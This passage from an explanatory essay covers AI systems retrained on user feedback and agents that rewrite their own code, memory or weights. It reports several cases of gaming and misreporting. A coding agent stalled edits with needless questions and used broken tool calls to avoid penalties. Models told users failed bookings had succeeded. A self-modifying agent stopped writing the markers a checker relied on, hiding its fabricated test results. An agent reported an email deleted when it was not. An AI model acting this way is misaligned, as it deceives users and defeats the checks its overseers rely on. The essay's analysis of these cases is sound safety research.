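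It is less clear that people usually prefer flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets in which people chose between answers. They chose the more agreeable answer somewhat more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the user was often right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes on answers, and −2.3 points in a dataset that sampled annotators across five countries. These were side-by-side choices, not thumbs ratings, so they don't directly test OpenAI's signal. They suggest, however, that a model could learn to take the user's side in a personal dispute from data in which people chose agreeable answers only slightly more often overall.

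Information about the user can also make a model more sycophantic without retraining, and restoring old weights would not remove that effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, putting a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases.

### Cursor's two retrained models

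Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports that it handles more than 400 million requests a day. He gives a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

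0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Training therefore favours showing a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Below that, showing nothing earns a higher reward. Cursor intended this because unwanted suggestions distract people. The actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and possible edits elsewhere in the code.

The policy gradient formula is valid only for answers that the current model produced. After each update, Cursor therefore has to release the new version and collect users' reactions to it before updating the model again. In September 2025, this took 1.5 to 2 hours.

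The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted a 28% higher share of them. For the same number of requests, programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), but were interrupted less often.

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The company collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' sessions, converts the users' reactions into rewards and updates all the model's weights. It then tests the new version on sets of tasks and releases it if it doesn't perform significantly worse than before.

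In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and delays fell by 10.3%. These figures, for both models, are Cursor's own claims, and the company published no sample sizes or margins of error with them. It also doesn't mention a person approving each version, and careful human review would be hard at that pace.

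### When asking a question scores better than trying

*Reward hacking* means getting a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from its edits, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written.

They don't publish the formula, but invented numbers show the problem. Suppose the agent gets 1 for an edit that the user keeps, −1 for an edit that the user undoes and 0 for a turn with no edit. On a hard task with a 40% chance of success, trying scores on average

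0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2

A question scores 0, so training favours the question, even if the user's request was already perfectly clear.

The user would rather the agent tried. If a good edit saves 30 minutes and a bad one takes 5 minutes to undo, an attempt saves on average

0.4 × 30 − 0.6 × 5 = 9 minutes

Attempting an edit is worthwhile for the user whenever the chance of success is above about 14%, but it raises the assistant's expected reward only when the chance is above 50%. Between those two figures, training discourages attempts, which raises the assistant's average reward but makes it less useful. Reducing the penalty for a bad edit from 1 to one-sixth would make the two thresholds equal in this example. But one user may need half a day to undo a mistake that another can undo in five minutes, so no single penalty suits every user.

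Some questions are worth asking, such as one whose answer would raise the agent's chance of success from 40% to 90%. A reward calculated separately for each turn can't distinguish this question from a pointless one, but a reward based on the outcome of the whole task could. Cursor saw in its monitoring that Composer was making fewer edits, and changed the reward function.

An earlier hack involved tool calls, the commands through which Composer reads files or runs programs. Cursor's training software originally discarded any example with a broken call. Composer began making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. The arithmetic of training may be enough to explain this, though Jackson and colleagues describe it as deliberate. Suppose that on a hard task the model makes a genuine attempt 90% of the time and a broken call 10% of the time. When the genuine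 attempts fail, training makes them less likely. Since the probabilities must add up to 100%, broken calls become more likely, even though no example rewarded one. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

Meta found a similar effect in a chatbot for the general public. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta AI to earn more heart reactions. Only about 0.1% of messages received one, so they first trained a *reward model* to predict which answers would. In a live test, the version with the strongest training got 28% more hearts than the baseline. It also said "bye" in 2.8% of its messages instead of 0.72%, sometimes repeatedly to people who had not finished talking.

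Per million messages, that is roughly 280 extra hearts and 21,000 extra messages with a goodbye. People often give a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data messages with "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The reward model had learned this pattern correctly, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. So the main fault was using hearts as the measure. The version with the extra goodbyes also scored 16% lower on helpfulness. A version with a third of the weight on hearts received 9.7% more of them and scored 4% lower on helpfulness.

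### Harm that appears after the next update

Users usually react within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit. If the code works at first but a security flaw turns up two months later, the training program will already have counted the edit as a success. At one version every five hours, Cursor could release 288 versions in those 60 days. Engineers could go back to an older version, but they would have to work out which was the last good one. The later versions would also have been trained on reactions to the flawed code.

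Small declines can add up even if every version passes its tests. If a developer compares each version with the one before and accepts a drop of up to 0.5% on some measure of quality, a new release every five hours could lower quality by about 15% in a week. Repeated MCAS commands added up in the same way. Comparing every version with one fixed reference would reveal the decline, as long as someone is measuring the quality that is declining.

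Users' reactions don't reflect harms they discover later. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on ratings from simulated users. In one scenario, the assistant's booking tool failed. The users gave poor ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, so the assistant learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. A real traveller might discover the truth at the airport, after giving the rating.

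In another scenario, the assistant gave advice on personal problems, and some simulated users rated it highly for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving the other 98% sensible advice. This would barely change an average over all users, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed it. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others. Language models played the users, and Williams and colleagues designed the scenarios so that harmful answers could earn good ratings. The experiments therefore show that such behaviour can develop, but not how common it would be in a real product.

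After its rollback, OpenAI planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help, but it conflicts with fast updating, because a reward based on how people feel after a month takes at least a month to collect. Han and colleagues also caution that very long-term signals, such as whether people keep using the service, can be much harder to predict from individual answers. A developer could still update every day on quick signals if it kept a small group of users on an old version for several months and compared them with everyone else. This would reveal some slow harms only after they had happened, and the comparison group would miss any improvements.

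### The case for updating often

A model that never changes becomes outdated. If its training ended in January, it has no information about a programming library released in June. *Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning in deployed systems, argues that the real world will always be more complex than a model can represent. It concludes that a system should keep learning as long as it receives a measurable reward, such as the rate at which programmers accept its suggestions.

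Frequent updates also let developers fix a mistake sooner once someone has found it. When Cursor corrects its reward function, the next version can be ready within hours. OpenAI didn't need this speed in April 2025 because it could restore a good older version. A quick update matters more when every earlier version has the same fault, or when going back would also remove a valuable improvement.

Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger are the best-documented example of correction through repeated updates. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions, eight of which came after the public launch and each went through a seven-day A/B test. Seven of those eight increased engagement, which measures how many people used the characters and how much they used them.

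In the live test of version 12, the amount of use per person fell by 2.9%. On conversations from real users, a reward model had rated its answers above the previous version's an unusually high 70.7% of the time, but on conversations from Meta's internal testing, a second reward model did so only 43.7% of the time. Version 12 had learned to score well with one reward model instead of satisfying users, and it used far too many emojis. The team decided to treat any win rate above 65% as a warning, and the next three versions did better. The team also used people's reactions more cautiously than Cursor did. Its main reward came from the preferences of trained annotators, and it ended up using live reactions only to help select examples for training.

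This is good evidence that repeated updates can correct a fault that shows up in a developer's own measurements within a week, but little evidence about whether they can correct other faults. For example, a character that made lonely people dependent on it might increase engagement and pass every one of these tests.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports that training a model on the feedback people gave during real conversations improved its results on one standard test but not on a harder one.

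Jackson and colleagues' stronger claim for live training is that real users are harder to fool than simulated ones. A model that cheats on a simulated task just gets a higher score, but a person who needs working code will complain, and each complaint can lead engineers to a fault in the reward. Federico Cassano, who leads research on Composer, adds in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models sometimes detect that an environment is simulated and behave differently in it.

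Their argument depends on a condition they state themselves, that the reward "truly captures what users want". This is at least partly realistic for code, because a crash is evidence of a problem however confident or friendly the assistant was. Someone who asks whether to leave their job can't test the answer that way, and the answer may influence both their decision and their rating. The people who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o before its release liked it, so faster retraining on their ratings would probably have made it worse.

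## Programs that rewrite their own code

The training program behind Cursor's Composer can produce new weights every five hours, but it doesn't change itself. Engineers rewrite its reward when they find a fault. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any of its own code, including the code that decides on rewrites, once it has proved that the change is worth making. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), no version was feasible until powerful language-model agents arrived, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, one such agent, tests its changes instead of proving that they are worth making.

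### A rewrite only after a proof

A Gödel machine starts with two pieces of software. One does the job, such as steering a robot, and can be any ordinary learning program. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for a new program together with a proof that switching to it pays. The machine switches at time t only if it has proved that

u(switch at t) > u(don't switch at t)

Here u is the *utility*, for example the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. Computing time counts against the utility, so a rewrite fails the test if installing it takes more time than it will ever save.

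If the machine doesn't switch, it keeps searching and may find a better rewrite later. Suppose a rewrite would raise the expected reward from 100 to 110, but further search can be expected to raise it to 120. The inequality required for switching is then false, and the machine won't find a proof of it as long as its axioms are sound. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem relies on this comparison. Given the machine's axioms, utility function and initial searcher, any switch it makes is better than waiting for whatever its searcher would have found next.

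The axioms must describe everything the proofs refer to. Schmidhuber lists the effect of each hardware instruction, the starting software, the rewards and costs, how the environment might behave, the rules of probability and the goal. The software can contain a full description of itself without circularity, much as a program can print its own code.

Some proofs should be easy. If a rewrite makes part of the proof searcher twice as fast and takes almost no time to install, the machine can prove that switching has the higher utility without calculating the utility of either choice.

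### Why it has stayed on paper

Useful proofs are hard to find. Schmidhuber's initial searcher runs many short proof-writing programs and divides its time among them according to their probability. If the programming language has K instructions, a program of length l gets about 1/Kˡ of the time. He proves that the search takes at most a constant multiple, roughly Kˡ, of the time the right program would take on its own. With 10 instructions and a program 20 instructions long, this multiple is about 10²⁰. If that program takes 1,000 steps and the computer performs a billion steps a second, the search could take about three million years. A better initial guess about which proofs to try would shorten the search. The machine may also speed up its own searcher, but only after it has proved that the change would be useful.

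The conclusion of a valid proof can also be false if an axiom is false. Suppose a self-rewriting autopilot has an axiom that its angle-of-attack sensors are always accurate. It could then prove that deleting the comparison between two sensors saves computing time and has no drawbacks. The new version would have MCAS's weakness, despite a valid proof that it was an improvement. Schmidhuber allows the axioms to describe a set of possible environments instead of one, which helps if the real environment is in the set.

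Nobody can write the axioms for a modern coding agent. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a tool for running tests. Even a tool that seems obviously useful may suit one setup but confuse the agent in another, depending on how the agent's language model was trained.

Even with perfect axioms and unlimited time, the machine would miss some real improvements because it could not prove them useful. Gödel showed that some true statements cannot be proved from any given consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic, and the statement that a rewrite is useful can be one of them.

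### No test works for every program

Rice's theorem means that no tool can decide, for every possible new version of a self-rewriting program, whether that version is safe. The theorem covers every property of a program's behaviour except those that all programs have or that none have.

No checker can determine, for every program, whether it will ever erase its log. If such a checker existed, it could be used to find out whether any other program P ever finishes. Someone could write a new program that runs P in a sealed-off simulation and then erases the log. The new program would erase the log only if P finishes, so the checker's result would show whether P finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every P.

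The theorem concerns a program's behaviour, not its text, so a checker can still tell whether a program has fewer than 1,000 lines. Engineers can also verify many individual programs and whole classes of restricted ones. For example, if a language allows only loops with a fixed number of repeats, every program in it finishes. If a controller has ten possible inputs and must answer within a second, engineers can run it on all ten to check whether its command always stays between 4 and 6.7, the range used earlier for the toy process.

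A checker for unrestricted programs can still be useful if it is allowed to answer "don't know". It then rejects every program it can't decide about, including some good ones. A Gödel machine works this way, making only the rewrites it can prove useful. Schmidhuber adds that the infinite range of inputs in Rice's theorem has little bearing on a machine with a limited life. That is fair, but checking every case a program could meet in that time may still take far too long.

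### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

Another difficulty appears when the new version will itself make decisions by proof. Suppose machine A takes an action only if it can prove from a set of axioms T that the action is safe. It considers handing over to a faster machine, B, with the same axioms and the same rule. A can't foresee each of B's actions, so it needs a general argument:

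1. B will act only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore everything B does will be safe.

A has to prove step 2 using T itself, but *Löb's theorem* (1955) limits what T can prove about its own proofs. If T proves the statement "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T also proves φ. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a proof system can therefore prove that its proofs of a statement would be correct only if it can already prove the statement. If A could prove step 2 for every possible action, T would also prove that flying into a mountain is safe. So unless T already proves false statements like this one, A can't approve B by this argument.

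In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle. They studied "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, like tiles in a repeating pattern.

A machine can approve a successor that uses weaker axioms. Let T0 be a set of axioms, and let T1 be T0 plus the assumption that T0 proves only truths. T2 adds the same assumption about T1, and so on. A machine using T1 can then trust one using T0. But each handover moves down a level, so a machine that starts with T5 could begin a chain of five successors, and the last could not approve another by the same method.

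Some rewrites avoid this obstacle. If B differs from A only in a faster subroutine that returns the same results, the outcomes of running A and running B depend equally on T, and A may be able to show that running B is better without proving that T is sound. The difficulty arises when A has to justify decisions that B hasn't made yet.

Researchers have proposed several ways around the obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests using the successor only as an assistant that proves theorems, without letting it act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. The restriction is easy to understand, but it removes the freedom that made the Gödel machine interesting.

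Changing the logic is another option. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about their own reasoning, and constructs two replacements that avoid the obstacle. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* finds it plausible that reasoners could trust themselves if they estimated how likely a statement is to be true instead of proving it.

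Probability may help in a related way. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents who reason probabilistically. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would preserve their properties from one version to the next, but Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

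Some readers doubted that the problem needed separate treatment. In a reply to the announcement of the tiling work, a researcher pointed out that nearly any form of learning is self-modification, and that existing algorithms do it all the time. The toy learner, for example, replaces its estimate at every step without proving anything about its future self, and the bounds on the estimate keep it safe. This answer works well as long as the learner can't edit the bounds. It has less force for a program that can rewrite anything, which is the case Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had in mind.

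### Replacing the proof with a test

Zhang and colleagues dropped the requirement for proof. Their Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is a coding agent that edits its own code and is then tested on a benchmark, a fixed set of programming tasks. They assume that an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at programming itself.

The DGM starts with one simple agent and keeps an archive of the agents that follow. Each round works like this:

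1. The search program picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed, then writes a proposal for one general improvement.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to carry out the proposal.
4. The new agent attempts 10 tasks. If it can no longer edit code, the search program discards it.
5. Agents that pass go on to a larger set of tasks. On the main benchmark, the most promising attempt 200 in all.
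6. The new agent joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where a is the share of tasks the agent solved and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solved half its tasks and has four such children gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent that solved only 30% but has no children gets about 0.12, so the search is slightly more likely to try the weaker agent next.

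The main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix reported faults in real Python projects. Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A SWE-bench run took about two weeks. *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of a run at around $22,000.

The SWE-bench figures are best read as relative gains. Epoch AI, which tracks AI benchmarks, rated SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" in September 2026. An OpenAI audit that February had found that models had seen some of the problems in training, and that the tests for many of the tasks it examined rejected correct solutions. These flaws affect the first and last agents alike, so a large improvement is still meaningful, but a score of 50% doesn't mean that the agent could fix half of the bugs a programmer might give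 it.

### How much came from self-improvement

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed or changed. These scores come from the subsets of tasks used during the search:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
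| No archive, latest working agent is the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In the third row, the original agent wrote all the changes, so no improvement to an agent could help with the next edit. The score still rose by 19 points on SWE-bench, so only the remaining 11 of the full system's 30 points can be credited to agents becoming better at editing themselves. That 11-point difference may not hold up, because the comparison comes from few runs. Three runs of the full DGM on Polyglot had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but the table gives a single figure for each altered version.

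The archive mattered more, because without it one bad edit handicapped every later agent and the system hardly improved. Even in the full DGM, only 51% of new agents could still edit code. The best agent's ancestors included two that scored lower than their parents, and a rule that accepted only improvements would have rejected them.

Picking the best of many agents also inflates its score. If 80 agents each had a 30% chance of solving any task, the luckiest would probably score about 46% on a set of 50 tasks, even though all were equally good. The Polyglot results are consistent with some inflation. The best agent was 24 points ahead of the first on the 50 tasks used for selection, but only 16.5 points ahead on the full benchmark.

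Scores on tasks from outside the search are therefore stronger evidence. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's 14.2%. The best agent from the Polyglot run scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with the starting agent's 20.0%. Zhang and colleagues also tested the finished agents with different language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of its tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. The Polyglot agent scored just over one percentage point higher than the starting agent with each of two new models. Zhang and colleagues take these results as evidence that the improvements are general, but the Polyglot edits seem to have suited mainly the model used in the search.

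### What was open to change

The language model's weights stayed fixed. The agents rewrote the ordinary code that gives the model its tools and instructions and determines what happens after each answer.

The first agent's editing tool could only display or overwrite whole files. A later agent gained a command that replaces one exact piece of text and makes no change if the text is missing or appears more than once. The same code change added tests for the command. Other agents began making several attempts at a task and asking a language model to choose the best one.

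The agents couldn't alter the archive, the rule for choosing parents or the benchmark. So although the DGM is named after Schmidhuber's machine, a fixed outer program determines which changes survive. Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM as an experiment and didn't use the resulting agents in real software projects.

### An edit that removed the evidence

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to fix a fault in the model. During long tasks, the model sometimes wrote out a command and an invented result as plain text, without running anything. In one example, it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none.

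To detect imitated tool calls, the agent's code inserted special markers into the log whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model must have been imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three tasks and could score up to 2 points, the first for a log without fabrication and the second for using tools every time it called the model.

One agent reached 1.67 by legitimate means, such as deleting claimed results when no tool had run. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after two edits, but it did so by reward hacking. It changed its code to stop writing the markers that the checker looked for, although the instructions said not to change them. The model could still fabricate results, but the checker could no longer detect them.

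Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions from the agents while the agents edited themselves, and report that such hacks were more frequent without this precaution. But the agents could edit the code that produced the markers, so they could still change half of the detector. A more robust check would run outside the agent, record every command, and compare that record with what the model claimed.

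Requiring proof would not have prevented this, because the proof would show only that a rewrite raises the score, not that the score was well chosen. A Gödel machine whose utility was this score, and whose axioms described the checker, could have proved that removing the markers gives the maximum score. That proof might even be shorter than one for a genuine repair.

### Later systems, and tools built during a task

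The 2026 survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes several related systems. Gödel Agent, which predates the DGM, replaces parts of its own program while it runs. The Huxley-Gödel Machine changes how parents are chosen, using the performance of all an agent's descendants, since an agent with a modest score may still produce good successors. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Hyperagents (2026) goes further than the DGM by also making the procedure that modifies the agent editable.

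Live-SWE-agent, which Xia and colleagues published in November 2025, changes its own program while working on a real task. It begins with about 100 lines of code and access to a command line. After every step, the model receives a short message prompting it to consider whether a new tool would help. If so, it writes and runs a script, which it can revise later. When working on a fault in library software, for instance, it wrote a program that displays catalogue records in readable form. These scripts add to the agent's program, but the loop that runs the agent doesn't change.

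Xia and colleagues compared it with the same simple agent without tool-building on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks:

| Model | Without tool-building | With tool-building |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 59.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.6% | 75.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% |

The gains are modest, at 16 to 24 extra tasks out of 500, but all four models improved. The cost per task hardly changed, except with Claude, where it rose from $0.56 to $0.68.

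On a smaller set of 60 tasks, Live-SWE-agent solved 65.0%, the Huxley-Gödel Machine 56.7% and the DGM 53.3%. Xia and colleagues took the other systems' results from earlier work, and the gap between the first two is only five tasks. The difference in preparation is clearer, as they list 1,231 hours for the DGM's search and none for Live-SWE-agent.

A better language model can also matter more than a better program around it. The simple agent solved 74.2% of its tasks with Gemini 3 Pro and no self-modification, while the DGM, using an older model, reached 50.0% after two weeks of rewriting its code. The comparison is rough because the task sets differ. Zhang and colleagues accept that newer models can manage with simpler code on current benchmarks, but expect advanced tools and external memory to still matter for harder work.

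Building tools during a task creates a safety risk. The DGM's agents are tested on a benchmark before they join the archive, whereas Live-SWE-agent can use a script as soon as the model has written it. If a search script skips some files without warning, the agent may conclude that a fault isn't there. But the agent starts each task with only its basic tools, so a bad script need not carry over to the next task unless someone saves it.

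### Sandboxes, version history and held-out tests

Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment with limited network access and strict time limits. The sandbox is an authority limit, since it restricts what the program can reach. Its time limits also deal with one practical consequence of Rice's theorem by stopping programs that would never finish. As long as the isolation holds, a bad rewrite can do little damage outside. But the edit that removed the markers happened entirely inside the sandbox and broke none of its limits. A sandbox also gives no protection once someone deploys an agent outside it.

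That edit was easy to explain because the archive keeps each agent and the exact lines that changed, so a person can see where the markers disappeared. People can read 80 such changes, but a system that makes thousands would need some way to choose which ones to show them. Rolling back is technically simple because every ancestor still exists. But many later agents descended from the one that gained the text-replacement command. A hidden fault in that agent could have passed to all of them, and rolling back to remove it would also discard their other improvements.

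Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, found that a contaminated benchmark can leave faults in self-modifying agents that often persist in later generations, even after further evolution on clean tests. Developers therefore need to record which benchmark each version evolved on, as well as its code, so that they can return to an agent from before the contamination.

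*Held-out tests* are tests that play no part in producing or choosing the agents. The tests in the DGM's main search were not fully held out. On SWE-bench, the model that proposed improvements could see the benchmark's private tests, although the agents couldn't see them while solving tasks. Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes by hand and found no answers written into the code. The gains on the other benchmark also count against hard-coded answers as the explanation, but hiding the tests from the proposing model would have been cleaner.

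A held-out set becomes less reliable with repeated use. If developers reject an agent because of its score and keep trying until another one passes, they are using the set to select the agent. The set also covers only what someone thought to measure and, like the iLet trial, can miss rare faults. A proof can cover every case that its axioms describe. It makes sense to reserve proof for small, stable parts, such as the program that enforces the time limit, and to test the rest.

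All three safeguards fail if the agent can edit them. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* that an agent that can redesign itself can also change any safeguard that is part of its design. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring an unmodifiable part that could evaluate the rest of the system and halt it. They also want future agents to improve the search procedure, which was fixed in the DGM. The two aims are compatible if designers separate how the system proposes changes from how it judges them. An agent could then try new ways of choosing parents or planning edits, while the scoring program, the logs and the control that stops the run stay on a machine it can't write to.

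## Agents that change their own memory, instructions or weights

The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote its own code over two weeks in a laboratory. Agents in everyday use change by simpler means. Many save notes on past tasks and load them later. Some keep the small programs they write, or edit the instruction file they load at the start of every session. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes self-improving agents as moving from research prototypes to deployed systems. In a few experiments, agents have also retrained the language model that runs them.

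### Which changes a person can read

How easily people can check an agent's change to itself depends on what it changed. If a customer-service agent edits the line in its instruction file that allows refunds only under company policy, a manager can compare the file with yesterday's version and restore the old text. A stored memory is also readable, but a note such as "customer very happy after quick refund" looks harmless, and its wording doesn't show how often the software will retrieve it or how the model will respond. A saved tool is code that an engineer can inspect and test, but a tool that is safe for one task may be unsafe for the next. Retrained weights are billions of numbers that no one can usefully read, so the developer has to test the model's behaviour.

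Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, turns this ordering into a rough score for how hard each kind of change is to govern:

score = rate of change × effect on later behaviour × (1 − reversibility) / (visibility + 0.05)

Each quantity runs from 0 to 1. With Tallam's illustrative values, instruction files score 0.02, memory 0.61 and weights 0.90. The values are guesses, so the ranking isn't a finding. But the formula explains why an instruction file that changes daily may be less worrying than weights that change monthly.

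A readable record can also be false. The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email* describes a study of six agents that ran on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, and could rewrite their own configuration files. When a researcher pressed one of them to delete an email, it reset its local mail program and reported the problem solved, but the email was still in the online inbox. If an agent stores a report like that, it will base later decisions on the mistake, and a person reading its memory would have no reason to suspect an error.

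Developers who have kept a copy of a model's old weights can restore the old model exactly by loading it. In that case, Lin and colleagues go too far when they add that developers can reverse changes to text but can't precisely roll back changes to weights. It is harder to remove one lesson while keeping everything the model learned after it.

Text has a version of this problem as well. Tallam gave an agent an instruction file that asked for careful answers, then replaced it with one that asked for quick, decisive answers. While the new file was in force, the agent dealt with users who rewarded speed and confidence, and it could store memories of them. Tallam then restored the original file but kept the memories. A second language model scored how decisive the answers were. The score was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 under the edited file and 5.4 after the restoration, so the share of the change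 that remained was

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

Restoring the original file did not restore the agent's original behaviour, but the edited file may not have caused the change that remained. The experiment had no run in which an agent with the original file met the same users, and memories of users who like fast answers might have made that agent more decisive too. The experiment was also small, with five test tasks and one judge.

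### Four ways an agent became less safe

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether agents become less safe as they improve themselves at ordinary work. They studied memory, tools, retraining and *workflow*, which is the sequence of steps an agent follows. For memory and workflow, they sent the agents requests for harmful software before and after the change, then tried adding a cautionary instruction:

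| Change | Measure | Before | After | After, with added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Harmful requests fulfilled | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests fulfilled | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

In the memory test, a coding agent built on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds on SWE-bench Verified, the set of ordinary software bugs that the Darwin Gödel Machine also worked on, and stored the strategies it learned. With those strategies in its context, it refused only about half of the harmful requests, a drop of 45 percentage points. Telling it to treat memories as references and not as rules recovered 12.5 of those points.

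The weights hadn't changed, so deleting the strategies would bring back the original refusal rate, but it would also erase whatever the agent had learned about fixing software. An iLet wearer faces the same choice with a factory reset. The before-and-after comparison has one weakness, because the agent had no stored text in the "before" condition. Part of the fall in refusals might therefore come from filling the context with coding advice of any kind.

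The workflow result has a simpler explanation. A search program called AFlow spent 20 rounds looking for the steps that gave the best results on programming exercises. The winning workflow made three independent attempts and then selected one. Shao and colleagues found that the selection step tended to prefer more detailed answers, including harmful ones. Suppose each attempt refuses 36.3% of the time, as the original agent did, and the selector takes a refusal only when it has nothing else. The chance that all three attempts refuse is

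0.363³ ≈ 0.048

This predicts a refusal rate of about 5%, close to the measured 5.6%. The model could have been just as cautious on each attempt as before.

An agent can also learn from its memory to chase good ratings. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the feedback each action had earned. In more than 60% of cases, leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated actions that had earned good feedback but went against the interests of the user or the company. Without the histories, none of the models chose those actions. Because the researchers wrote the histories, the figure isn't an estimate of how often this happens in real businesses.

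Such a change can come suddenly. In a longer simulation, an agent handled 100 rounds of customer requests, and its safety was stable until round 60, when it collapsed. The logs showed that in the previous ten rounds the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. From then on it treated refunds as the way to get high ratings.

Shao and colleagues tested tool reuse by giving agents 25 pairs of tasks. An agent could write a tool during the first task and reuse it in the second, which carried a security risk. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. In slightly more than half of those failures, the saved tool was faulty. In the rest, the tool was sound but the agent left out a check that the new task needed, so a reviewer who read only the tool's code would have missed these failures. The main results don't show how agents would have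 done if they had written a new tool for the second task, so how much of the risk came from reuse is unclear.

Agents were also poor at vetting other people's code. When the researchers hid malicious code in 371 copies of public software projects, the most cautious of six models refused to adopt 27 of them, about 7%. Given a one-sentence instruction to assess each project's safety first, the same model refused 69%, but it would still have turned nearly a third of the malicious projects into tools.

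Retraining caused a slower decline in safety. In a method called Absolute Zero, a model writes coding problems for itself and trains on its attempts to solve them. Every model that Shao and colleagues tested became less safe after training on data it had generated, even when the data contained nothing openly harmful. Safety fell gradually over 200 training steps. A separate agent that operates a computer avoided phishing websites before it retrained itself but not afterwards. Additional safety training raised one Absolute Zero model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before self-training.

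*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, cites evidence that agents that browse the web or act in physical settings can become less safe through experience of harmless tasks. Deliberate attacks are another risk. Lin and colleagues tried 40 attacks on Hermes, an open-source agent designed to improve itself, and its security scanner blocked only one on the path the agent uses for its own updates.

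### Lessons that a model writes for itself

In Absolute Zero, the model invents its own problems. SEAL, a system that Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT published in June 2025, instead has a model rewrite new information into training notes:

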